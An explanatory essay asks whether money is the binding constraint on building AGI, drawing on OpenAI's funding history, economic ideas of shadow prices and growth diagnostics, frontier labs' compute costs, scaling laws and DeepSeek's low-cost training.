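# Is money the binding constraint on building artificial general intelligence?

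## The claim that AGI needs investors' money

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines it more narrowly as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, organisations that train AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In March 2019 its leaders opened a for-profit arm and gave investors a stake in it, arguing that AGI would take billions of dollars and that a nonprofit could not raise that much. That argument is partly about money and partly about who is in charge, and either part could be true without the other.

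### Compute, and three ways to pay for it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using data until the model performs well. Inference means running the trained model, for customers or for the lab's own research. Both use compute, or computing capacity. Thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips provide it, housed in data centres with the electricity to run them. Analysts often measure compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The main financial difference for a lab is that it has to pay for training before it has anything to sell, while customers can pay for the inference they use.

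In the meantime, the money can come from donors, lenders or buyers of equity. Donors get nothing back. Lenders are owed repayment with interest on fixed dates, whether or not the borrower prospers. They therefore look for steady income or assets they could seize, and a young research lab has little of either. Buyers of equity are not promised repayment, but they get a share of the company and of whatever it earns or sells for. Equity normally combines this claim on profits (cash-flow rights) with a say in choosing directors and making big decisions (control rights).

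A nonprofit has no owners, so it has no shares to sell. *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, an AI Central newsletter article on the lawsuit between OpenAI's founders, argues that this caused OpenAI's trouble, because organisations that cannot issue equity struggle to pay for frontier compute and cannot match the stock that rivals offer staff.

### From a $1 billion pledge to a for-profit arm

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) said that the lab's funders had committed $1 billion and that the lab expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The funders included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. Altman and Greg Brockman, the lab's first technology chief, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook,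 and he promised to cover whatever nobody else provided.

About a seventh of the pledge, $137 million, arrived in cash, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), which also lists computing credits and discounts worth at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that less than $45 million came from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk testified in April 2026 that he gave $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (Bloomberg, 2026). His lawsuit puts the amount at roughly $44 million, as The Next Web reported, and in 2023 he claimed on social media to have given $100 million. All but the last of these figures for Musk's contribution are less than a twentieth of the $1 billion he had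 offered to guarantee.

The founders' private emails record how their view of the cost changed, but they should be read with care. They became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, in which each side had a case to make. Musk's lawyers argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which Altman and Brockman then breached. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk himself had joined in planning a for-profit company, as Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) recounts. The jury found that he had sued too late. OpenAI published its own selection of emails in 2024, while the suit was running. The fullest collection, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, combines that selection with emails from the court file, which include some of the messages least helpful to OpenAI's account.

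In February 2016, OpenAI's founders were worried about the cost of salaries, not compute. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that top people produce such ideas. He said massive clusters of computers were well worth having but mattered less. OpenAI was offering recruits $175,000 a year plus a $125,000 bonus, and one candidate was earning $800,000 at Facebook.

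By June 2017, when OpenAI was training software to play the video game Dota 2, Sutskever had changed his mind. He told Musk that a big cluster used to let a lab run many experiments at once, which he thought was worth little, so a university group could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of GPUs, making it a hundred times bigger than one machine could manage in about the same time. To compete, a lab therefore needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before. Musk replied that they should find the least expensive way to keep compute from being a constraint.

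A month later Sutskever gave figures in an email that OpenAI (2024) reproduced in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially every year, and AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He still thought several key ideas were missing. But he compared AI to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small, and he expected researchers to find the right algorithms once big enough experiments took only a week or so to run.

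The $10 billion was a guess, and there is reason to distrust it, because Sutskever also predicted in the same email that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. It was also a total, whereas OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the founders had realised they would need billions of dollars *per year*, much more than Sutskever's email asked for. If anything, the guess was low. OpenAI was still using a figure of about $10 billion in 2019, but by the end of 2024 it cited the hundreds of billions that large companies were investing as a sign of what building AGI would really take. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that in December 2026 the company was struggling to close a single funding round of $20 billion.

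OpenAI's accounts for 2017 show no shortage of money for the lab as it then was, though the founders lacked money for the lab they planned to build. *Why a $1 billion commitment wasn't enough*, published in the San Francisco Business Times in March 2019, summarises the 2017 tax return, which lists revenue of $33.2 million and expenses of $28.6 million. More than half of the expenses went on pay and $7.9 million on cloud computing. Funding was in doubt in autumn 2017, when Musk stopped his quarterly gifts and Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries. But in December 2018 Altman told Musk that the lab had enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth.

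OpenAI's founders looked for money in several places. In August 2017, OpenAI's software beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of Dota, and Musk called the win the trigger for the next step. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise far more than $100 million at the outset because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. The founders negotiated over a for-profit company for six weeks, until Sutskever and Brockman sent a message objecting to terms they feared could leave Musk in sole control of AGI. In that message, they admitted that they hadn't pressed the point earlier because of the prospect of a financial return in two or three years.

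After the for-profit plan failed, OpenAI turned back to philanthropy. In a message now in the court file, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and the lab, told him that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions, though he mentioned a donor who might give about $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. That donor had made no firm commitment. The message is consistent with OpenAI's later account that it needed billions, but it shows that nobody had yet tested how much donors would give.

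By January 2018 the founders had considered offering a cryptocurrency, and Musk had refused to support it. Musk then wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired at Tesla, sent him figures for comparison. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute. Its parent company had made around $20 billion in profit that year, so Google could afford to fund DeepMind even if it earned nothing. Karpathy advised attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk forwarded the message to Brockman and Sutskever and endorsed it, adding that even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google. According to OpenAI, joining Tesla would have given it a billion-dollar budget immediately, but the staff did not want to work there. Musk left the board in February.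 In December he wrote to the others that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

Altman had meanwhile been designing shares with a capped return. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) announced a company that the nonprofit's board would control and whose first investors could receive at most a hundred times what they put in. It expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. In the draft that Altman sent Musk five days before the announcement, OpenAI also said that it had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit, but the published version omitted this. A week after the announcement, Brockman told the *San Francisco Business Times*, "It's not about fundraising being hard, but we need many more billions." The company raised just over $100 million in its first round, from investors including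 Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year.

### The argument in five premises

OpenAI's leaders did not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it depends on five premises:

1. Advanced AI takes more compute and staff than donors can pay for.
2. A lab with enough money can get what it lacks.
3. Investors supply such sums only for a return.
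4. A legal structure can pay that return and leave control with people bound to a mission.
5. Who holds control changes what is built.

The case for leaving the nonprofit form depends only on the first three. The other two answer the objection that taking investors' money would give them control of the mission. If it made no difference to the technology who ran a lab, an ordinary company would have served OpenAI just as well as a newly invented structure.

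How far donations could go depends on the year. They covered OpenAI's spending of $28.6 million in 2017. The hundreds of millions that Brockman and Sutskever hoped for would have paid for the 5,000 GPUs many times over, though not for a decade of exponential growth. In court, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised philanthropy as an alternative, pointing out to Altman that Stanford University had raised $3 billion (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman replied that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit. This did not fully answer Molo, because Altman was referring to the value of the stake that OpenAI's nonprofit now holds in the company. In 2019 the founders were looking for about $10 billion, and $3 billion would have been a substantial part of that.

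Sutskever's July 2017 email also shows how heavily the claim depends on the assumption that money can buy what a lab lacks. He wrote that the number of smart people trying out ideas was holding OpenAI back, and he was betting that hardware would lead to ideas nobody yet had. Money helps a lab only if the chips are for sale and the people can be hired. One lab can outbid another for both, but all the labs can't outbid each other at once, so the assumption may hold for OpenAI and fail for the field.

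The early investors don't fit the third premise neatly. In March 2018 Zilis reported that four or five large corporations seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", and a year later Altman assured Musk that the first investors understood they should never expect a profit. According to *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026), Microsoft's technology chief testified in 2026 that the company also wanted help competing with Google, and that many of its own people doubted OpenAI's promises. These investors still took a capped claim on profits rather than donating their money. The record supports the view that investors want something in return, though not necessarily cash.

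### Who has held the claim and who has denied it

Altman fully accepts the claim that AGI needs investors' money. He testified in 2026 that a for-profit was the only way to raise what safe and powerful AI would cost, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk agrees about how much money is needed and does not object to for-profit AI companies as such, but he told the jury that turning a nonprofit into one was "having your cake and eating it too". Karpathy thought in 2018 that compute was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient, but he warned that investors might push a for-profit OpenAI in the wrong directions. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, does not dispute the need for capital but insists on the safeguards that came with it, above all the nonprofit's control.

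Fewer people deny the claim outright. Sutskever did in early 2016, when he thought ideas mattered more than computing clusters, but he later gave up that view. Molo denied that the money had to come from investors. Karan Girotra, a Cornell Tech professor whom O'Brien interviewed, takes a middle position. He says that nonprofit money can build big things, but that AI was a risky investment in OpenAI's early years. The Chinese lab DeepSeek denies that money is its problem.

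## What makes a constraint binding

No lab, including DeepSeek, can train a model without money. When DeepSeek's leaders deny that money is their problem, they mean that more of it would not get them much further. Economists call a limit *binding* if loosening it would by itself improve the result, and *slack* if loosening it would change nothing.

### Shadow prices and slack

The terms come from constrained optimisation, the mathematics of making a result, such as profit or research output, as large as possible with limited resources. The shadow price of a limit is how much the best achievable result rises when the limit loosens by one unit. If V(b) is the best result possible with an amount b of some resource, the shadow price is the slope of V at b. A limit is slack when the best plan leaves some of the resource unused. Its shadow price is then zero, because a little more of the resource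 would not improve the result.

*Duality*, a textbook chapter by Van Roy and Mason, works through the example of a factory that makes cars and trucks. The factory has limited capacity for car assembly, truck assembly, metal stamping and engine assembly. The most profitable plan is to build about 20,400 cars and 6,500 trucks, which earns $77.3 million and uses all the stamping and engine assembly capacity. Expanding stamping capacity by one percentage point would add $681,000 to profit, and the same expansion of engine assembly would add $92,000. The plan also uses about 90% of car assembly capacity, but adding more would not raise profit, so a resource can be heavily used without being a binding constraint.

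Shadow prices hold only for small changes. If the factory expanded engine assembly far enough, truck assembly would replace it as a binding constraint. So anyone who asks whether money is a binding constraint has to say how much more money they mean.

A resource with a shadow price of zero can still be valuable for other uses. McGraw-Hill's *An Economic Interpretation of the Dual Problem and the Simplex Method* (2021) uses the economists' term "free good" for a resource that the best plan does not exhaust. If a lab's best research plan leaves some of its money unspent, money is a free good for that research, even though the lab can still earn interest on it.

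### A lab with $10 billion

Suppose a lab's yearly research output is F = K^0.6 × L^0.4, where K is compute and L is staff. The exponents are invented for illustration. With these exponents, 1% more compute raises output by about 0.6%, 1% more staff raises it by about 0.4%, and doubling both doubles output. Each unit of compute or staff costs $1 billion, and the lab has $10 billion.

If the lab can buy as much compute and staff as it can pay for, it gets the most output by splitting its budget in proportion to the exponents. It buys six units of compute and four of staff, which gives an output of about 5.10. Money is then the only binding constraint, and another $1 billion, split the same way, adds about 0.51.

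Now suppose that suppliers can deliver only three units of compute. The lab takes all three and spends the other $7 billion on staff, and output falls to about 4.21. More money still helps, because it pays for more staff, but they have too few machines to work with. The shadow price of money drops to about 0.24 per $1 billion. (That is the slope at the starting point; a whole extra $1 billion adds slightly less, 0.23.)

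The compute limit now binds as well. If a fourth unit came on sale at the normal price of $1 billion, the lab would move that amount from staff to compute and gain 0.49, about twice what $1 billion of new money would bring. For a small addition of compute, it would give up staff spending at a rate of up to $3.5 billion per unit, a premium of $2.5 billion per unit over the normal price. That premium is the shadow price of the compute limit in dollars. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that managers can go wrong by forgetting that a shadow price comes on top of costs they have already counted.

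Finally, suppose the lab can also hire at most four units of staff. It buys three units of compute and hires four of staff, which gives an output of about 3.37. It still has $3 billion left, so more money would not increase its output.

| What the lab can buy | Compute | Staff | Output | Gain from another $1 billion | Gain if one more unit of compute is on sale | Gain if one more unit of staff is on sale |
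|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything it can afford | 6 | 4 | 5.10 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| At most 3 of compute | 3 | 7 | 4.21 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0 |
| At most 3 of compute and 4 of staff | 3 | 4 | 3.37 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The phrase "the binding constraint" is often misleading because several limits can bind at once. When only compute is scarce, someone who says the lab needs money and someone who says it needs chips are both right. They can still disagree about which would help more, but comparing shadow prices isn't enough to settle that, since a unit of one may be much harder to get than a unit of the other. Van Roy and Mason recommend expanding metal stamping before engine assembly only if a percentage point of each costs the same.

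When a lab is short of chips, how much more money helps depends on how well extra staff can make up for the missing compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and the formula above assumes that staff can replace compute fairly well. A teaching calculator from Stanford instead assumes that no part of the compute supply chain can replace another, so usable compute grows only as fast as the slowest part. By default, chip production grows by 45% a year, networking by 35%, memory bandwidth by 28% and energy capacity by 15%, so usable compute grows by 15%. Faster growth in chip production adds nothing. Raising energy growth to 50% lifts the total only to 28%, because memory bandwidth then becomes the bottleneck. In a real system, according to the calculator's documentation, several shortages can each partly limit growth. But if the imaginary lab needed exactly two units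 of staff for every three of compute, a limit of three units of compute would leave $5 billion of its budget unspent, and more money wouldn't help even with plenty of staff for hire.

### How to tell from outside

Nobody has a formula for a real lab's output. Development economists have the same problem with countries. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argues that governments should look for the constraint with the largest shadow price, using evidence from prices and behaviour, instead of working through long lists of reforms.

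Hausmann and colleagues mainly compare Brazil and El Salvador, which both saved little, invested little and grew slowly. Savings were scarce in Brazil. The overnight interest rate was over 30% after inflation in 1998, the country had borrowed as much as it could abroad, and growth rose and fell with its access to foreign money. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in Latin America, and its banks had so much spare cash that they were lending to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment barely changed. Hausmann's team concluded that El Salvador lacked profitable things to invest in, so more finance would have helped it little.

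Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner turned this reasoning into a set of tests in 2008, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, uses them to decide what to fund. As set out in MCC's *Constraints Analysis*, a binding constraint should leave four signs:

- The scarce input has a high price.
- Investment or growth tends to move when the supply of the input changes.
- People go to real expense or risk to get round the shortage.
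- Businesses that need little of the input do well, while those that need a lot of it struggle or are missing, much as camels thrive in a desert and hippos don't.

A small quantity of something does not by itself prove that it is a binding constraint. A country may have little credit, for example, simply because few firms want to borrow. According to MCC's *Guidelines for the Constraints to Economic Growth Analysis*, past studies found 3.5 binding constraints on average, and a country that names more has to meet a heavy burden of proof.

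A lab pays for funding with interest or a share of the company. If money is the binding constraint, the lab should accept expensive terms, try unusual ways of raising funds, and produce more after it raises them. OpenAI's founders considered a cryptocurrency and capped investors' returns. These unusual approaches are good evidence that the founders *believed* money was holding them back, but weaker evidence that more money would have raised the lab's output.

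All of these signs can mislead. A chipmaker may ration its customers instead of raising its prices, so the list price won't reflect the shortage. Labs also tend to raise money when their research is going well, so progress after a funding round may have little to do with the money. The payments from Salvadorans abroad made a better test because they did not depend on how well local firms were doing. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, concedes that nobody can be certain they have found the right constraint. He defends the method because it makes people who recommend a remedy say which constraint it addresses and what evidence they have for that constraint. Someone who says that AGI needs investors' money is recommending such a remedy.

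### Distinctions that change the answer

**Necessary and binding.** The lab described earlier can get only three units of compute and four of staff. If its funders took away all its money, research would stop, but another $1 billion would change nothing. Money is therefore necessary to this lab but not binding. Harvard's Growth Lab describes its task as finding which of the many things growth needs is holding it back most. The founders' emails about the cost of hardware support the view that AGI requires billions of dollars, but they don't establish whether another billion would help a lab that already has several.

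A lab that would much rather have chips than the money they cost is short of chips, even if its managers describe the problem as one of money. Suppose a lab is offered either $1 billion in cash or a unit of compute that costs $1 billion. If it can buy whatever it likes, it won't care which it gets. If it can buy only three units of compute but plenty of staff, the cash adds 0.23 to its output and the compute adds 0.79. If staff are scarce too, the cash adds nothing and the compute adds 0.63.

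When the supply of compute and staff is fixed, more money can raise one lab's output without raising the whole field's. Suppose ten identical labs have $10 billion each and share a world supply of 60 units of compute and 40 of staff. At $1 billion a unit, each lab buys six units of compute and four of staff and produces 5.10, for a total of 51. If one lab's budget doubles, it bids for more compute and staff, which raises prices by 10%, and its output rises to about 9.28. The other nine can afford less, and each one's output falls to about 4.64. The richer lab's gain equals its rivals' combined loss, so the total is still 51.

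If every lab's budget doubles instead, prices double and each lab ends up with the same compute and staff as before. Rodrik describes the same effect in countries where a lack of savings limits investment: reforms that make firms keener to invest push up interest rates. Each lab would still benefit from having more money than the others. At the new prices, another $1 billion for one lab alone would add about a quarter of a unit to its output, at the others' expense. Labs' reports that they are short of money are therefore poor evidence that money is the binding constraint on the field as a whole.

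**This year and this decade.** Money that achieves nothing this year can achieve a lot by the end of the decade, because the world's supply of chips and researchers is nearly fixed overnight but can grow over ten years. If all ten labs kept their doubled budgets for a decade, high prices would give chipmakers a reason to build factories and students a reason to train. If the supply of both compute and staff doubled, prices would fall back to $1 billion a unit and each lab would produce 10.2. If only compute doubled, each would produce about 7.7.

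New constraints can also appear as an economy grows. The Dominican Republic grew very fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues take this as a sign that weak institutions, which had mattered less at first, held the country back more as it grew. The Stanford calculator compares growth rates, so it is better suited to the long run than to the present. The slowest-growing part of a supply chain will eventually become the bottleneck, but there may be plenty of it today.

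A constraint can determine whether AGI is possible or only how soon it comes. Suppose that AGI takes 50 units of research. A lab that produces 5.10 a year needs just under ten years, and one that produces 3.37 needs about fifteen, so loosening a constraint changes only the date. But if the decisive training run needs six units of compute at once, a lab that can never get more than three will never complete it. Sutskever made a similar point in 2017 when he compared AI to physics with a particle accelerator that is too small. And if AGI depends on an idea that neither more compute nor more staff would produce, the 50-unit total can't be used to predict whether or when it will arrive.

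The date also depends on whether the labs share what they learn. If the ten labs keep their results secret, AGI arrives when the first of them reaches 50 units. With supplies still fixed, doubling one lab's budget shortens the wait from 9.8 years to 5.4, although the field does no more research. Doubling every lab's budget leaves the wait at 9.8 years. If the labs publish everything and build on each other's work, only their combined output of 51 units a year matters, and neither change makes AGI arrive sooner.

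## What frontier AI costs and what the money buys

OpenAI argues that it needs investors' money because advanced AI takes more compute and staff than donors can pay for. That was a forecast in 2019, but we can now check it against financial accounts. Two Chinese labs have listed on the stock market, Anthropic has published a prospectus for its own listing, and a journalist has obtained OpenAI's audited figures.

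### Where the money goes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing and finances, has broken down the costs of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The first two are small Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch estimated Anthropic's figures, starting from press reports of the company's own projections in December 2025. R&D compute here covers experiments, data generation and training.

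| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

On these figures, compute makes up 70% of Anthropic's costs, 57% of MiniMax's and 62% of Z.ai's. Epoch's estimate of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's compute in 2025 was a little low. The company's draft prospectus gives $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In 2017, by contrast, OpenAI spent more on pay than on compute.

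OpenAI spends more than all three put together. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that its costs were $34 billion in 2025, based on audited documents that the Financial Times verified. R&D accounted for $19.2 billion of that, and the direct cost of serving customers for $7.5 billion. The R&D figure includes researchers' pay, but $10.6 billion of it went to Microsoft, most likely for training models.

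Spending grew again in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that $2.38 billion of this went on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and the company's own use of its model, Claude. Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of the latest rise reflects higher prices. Anthropic blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on $5 billion of capacity secured at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

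OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Brockman told the court in May that it spent roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The 2017 figure looks too high, since it exceeds the lab's total expenses for that year. OpenAI's tax return for 2017 lists $7.9 million for cloud computing, and the expected spending for 2026 is more than 6,000 times that. Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs in 2017. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, each far more powerful than the GPUs he wanted.

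Labs rent most of this capacity, but someone has to pay to build it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. These figures come from a model of an American site full of Nvidia servers, and real sites will differ. Spread over the life of the equipment, the total cost is about $8.5 billion a year. This annual cost depends heavily on how soon the chips become obsolete. Epoch AI estimates about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

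### Most research compute goes on finding out what works

The quoted cost of training a model usually covers only the final training run, which produces the model a lab releases. That run is a small part of what the lab spends on development. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs.

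Denain and Wu then checked whether OpenAI was unusual. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated how many calculations it took to train each released model, converted these into hours of chip time, and priced the hours at $1.50 to $3 each. They compared the totals with the R&D compute spending reported in the companies' listing documents. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

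The rest pays for exploration. A lab can't know in advance which changes to a model's design, data or training method will still help at full size, so it tests many of them on smaller models and drops most. It also runs existing models to generate training data and trains some models that it never releases.

The percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one video generator, Hailuo 02. Leaving out all the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes the spending on Hailuo's development. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the money. Still, a lab that budgeted only for its final run would need roughly four to ten times that budget.

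It would also have to pay again soon. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D in the four months before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Over the next four months, until GPT-5.2 succeeded GPT-5, OpenAI's products earned about $2 billion more than they cost to run. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The $5 billion estimate may be low, because the paper assumes that OpenAI spent $15 billion on R&D over the year, which is less than the audited figure.

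### What another dollar buys

*Scaling laws* link money to capability. These formulas predict how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of data and compute used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, made them prominent in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured a model's *loss*, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, and found that loss falls as a power law: multiplying compute by a given factor divides the loss by the same factor each time, however much compute the lab started with.

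Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind refined the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. One version of their result is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of words or word fragments in its training data. The 1.69 is loss that no model of this kind can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are avoidable, and shrink as the model and its data grow. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so doubling the size of the model and the data takes four times the compute. If a lab divides its compute between the two in the best way, the avoidable loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.154. (That exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 divided by 0.34 + 0.28.)

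Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a training run, the run's avoidable loss is indexed to 100, and compute costs the same per unit at any scale. Spending $10 billion instead would lower the avoidable loss to about 70, and spending $100 billion would lower it to 49. Adding $1 billion to the original budget would lower the loss by 10 points, while adding $1 billion to a $10 billion budget would lower it by only one.

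Altman's simpler rule, from his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. The two rules compare as follows for each tenfold increase.

| Spending | Avoidable loss | Fall in loss from another $1 billion | Intelligence on Altman's rule | Gain from another $1 billion |
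|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| $10 billion | 70 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.041 |
| $100 billion | 49 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.0043 |

Under a logarithmic rule, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the dollars already spent. A lab that has spent $50 billion gets a fiftieth as much from its next dollar as a lab that has spent $1 billion. On either rule, the shadow price of money falls towards zero without reaching it, so long as the lab can buy the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that keeping up the recent pace of progress takes exponentially growing amounts of capital.

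Altman argued that it is worth paying ten times as much for the same step in intelligence because the economic value of intelligence rises much faster than intelligence itself, making each step worth far more than the last. He saw no reason for the exponential growth in investment to stop soon. He had an obvious interest in persuading investors, and scaling laws do not establish his claim about value. They predict loss, and nobody has a reliable formula for turning loss into useful work. A small drop in loss can go with a large jump on one task and no change on another.

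Competition is a less ambitious reason for labs to spend heavily. Customers can switch to whichever model is best, as OpenAI found with GPT-5, so a slightly better model can bring in a lot of revenue even when it contributes little to science. That would explain why each lab spends so much even if the returns to the field as a whole were poor.

The worked example is also a long extrapolation. Hoffmann's team trained models that cost far less than $1 billion and studied only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs now spend heavily on later stages, in which models practise solving problems, and on letting models reason for longer when they answer. Better algorithms also shift the whole curve, so the same money buys more each year.

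### The cheap-model objection

In December 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V3, which on many tests rivalled the best American models of a few months earlier. DeepSeek put the training cost at about $5.6 million. If that were the price of a frontier model, donors could easily pay it, since OpenAI's nonprofit spent five times as much in 2017.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the lab arrived at the figure. Training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went to the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The price is in line with the range that Denain and Wu use, and there is no good reason to doubt the sum. But the figure covers only the final run, and the report says it excludes earlier research and experiments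 on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of building DeepSeek's own cluster.

If V3's final run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at the three labs that Denain and Wu studied, the full compute bill would have been between $25 million and $58 million. This range is only illustrative, since DeepSeek may have used a larger or smaller share for its final run. The $5.6 million itself should be compared with the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, which is still about ninety times as much, although it paid for several models.

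So the correction weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. DeepSeek did train a strong model for very little money. A shortage of chips gave it a reason to be efficient, and it published many of its methods. But richer labs can use the same methods with more compute. Anthropic's compute bill was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, just after DeepSeek's V3 came out, and nearly four times that a year later.

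A follower also has less to find out. Denain and Wu write that it can save on exploration by reading papers, picking up rumours, studying how a leading model behaves, or training on that model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because a lab can then stop looking elsewhere.

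If followers skip much of the exploration, final training runs should take up a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to draw a conclusion from three companies. The absolute amounts are more informative. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent about 3% as much on R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, and Z.ai spent about 4% as much.

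They are not far behind for it. In October 2026 the best open-weight model in tests of cyber capabilities, meaning the best of those that anyone can download, was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Cyber skills are one field among many, but the result agrees with a broader measure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which had Chinese models trailing the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Frontier labs have multiplied their spending many times over since then without shaking off the followers. (Seven months may be worth more than it used to be, though, if progress has sped up.)

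The cheap models show that a lab can eventually have a given capability without being very rich, but they do not show that a poor lab can get there first. Their savings depend partly on somebody else paying for the exploration, and if every lab waited to follow, there would be nobody to learn from. Getting there first mattered a great deal to OpenAI's founders because they wanted to be a counterweight to Google, and they would be a weak one if they were always seven months behind.

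### What donors could pay for

Anthropic spent more on compute between July and September than the Gates Foundation, one of the largest charities in the world, has budgeted for all of 2026 ($9 billion). OpenAI's $50 billion in compute spending for the year is slightly more than the annual budget of about $48 billion at the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $5 billion to build, or some five weeks of OpenAI's compute spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices.

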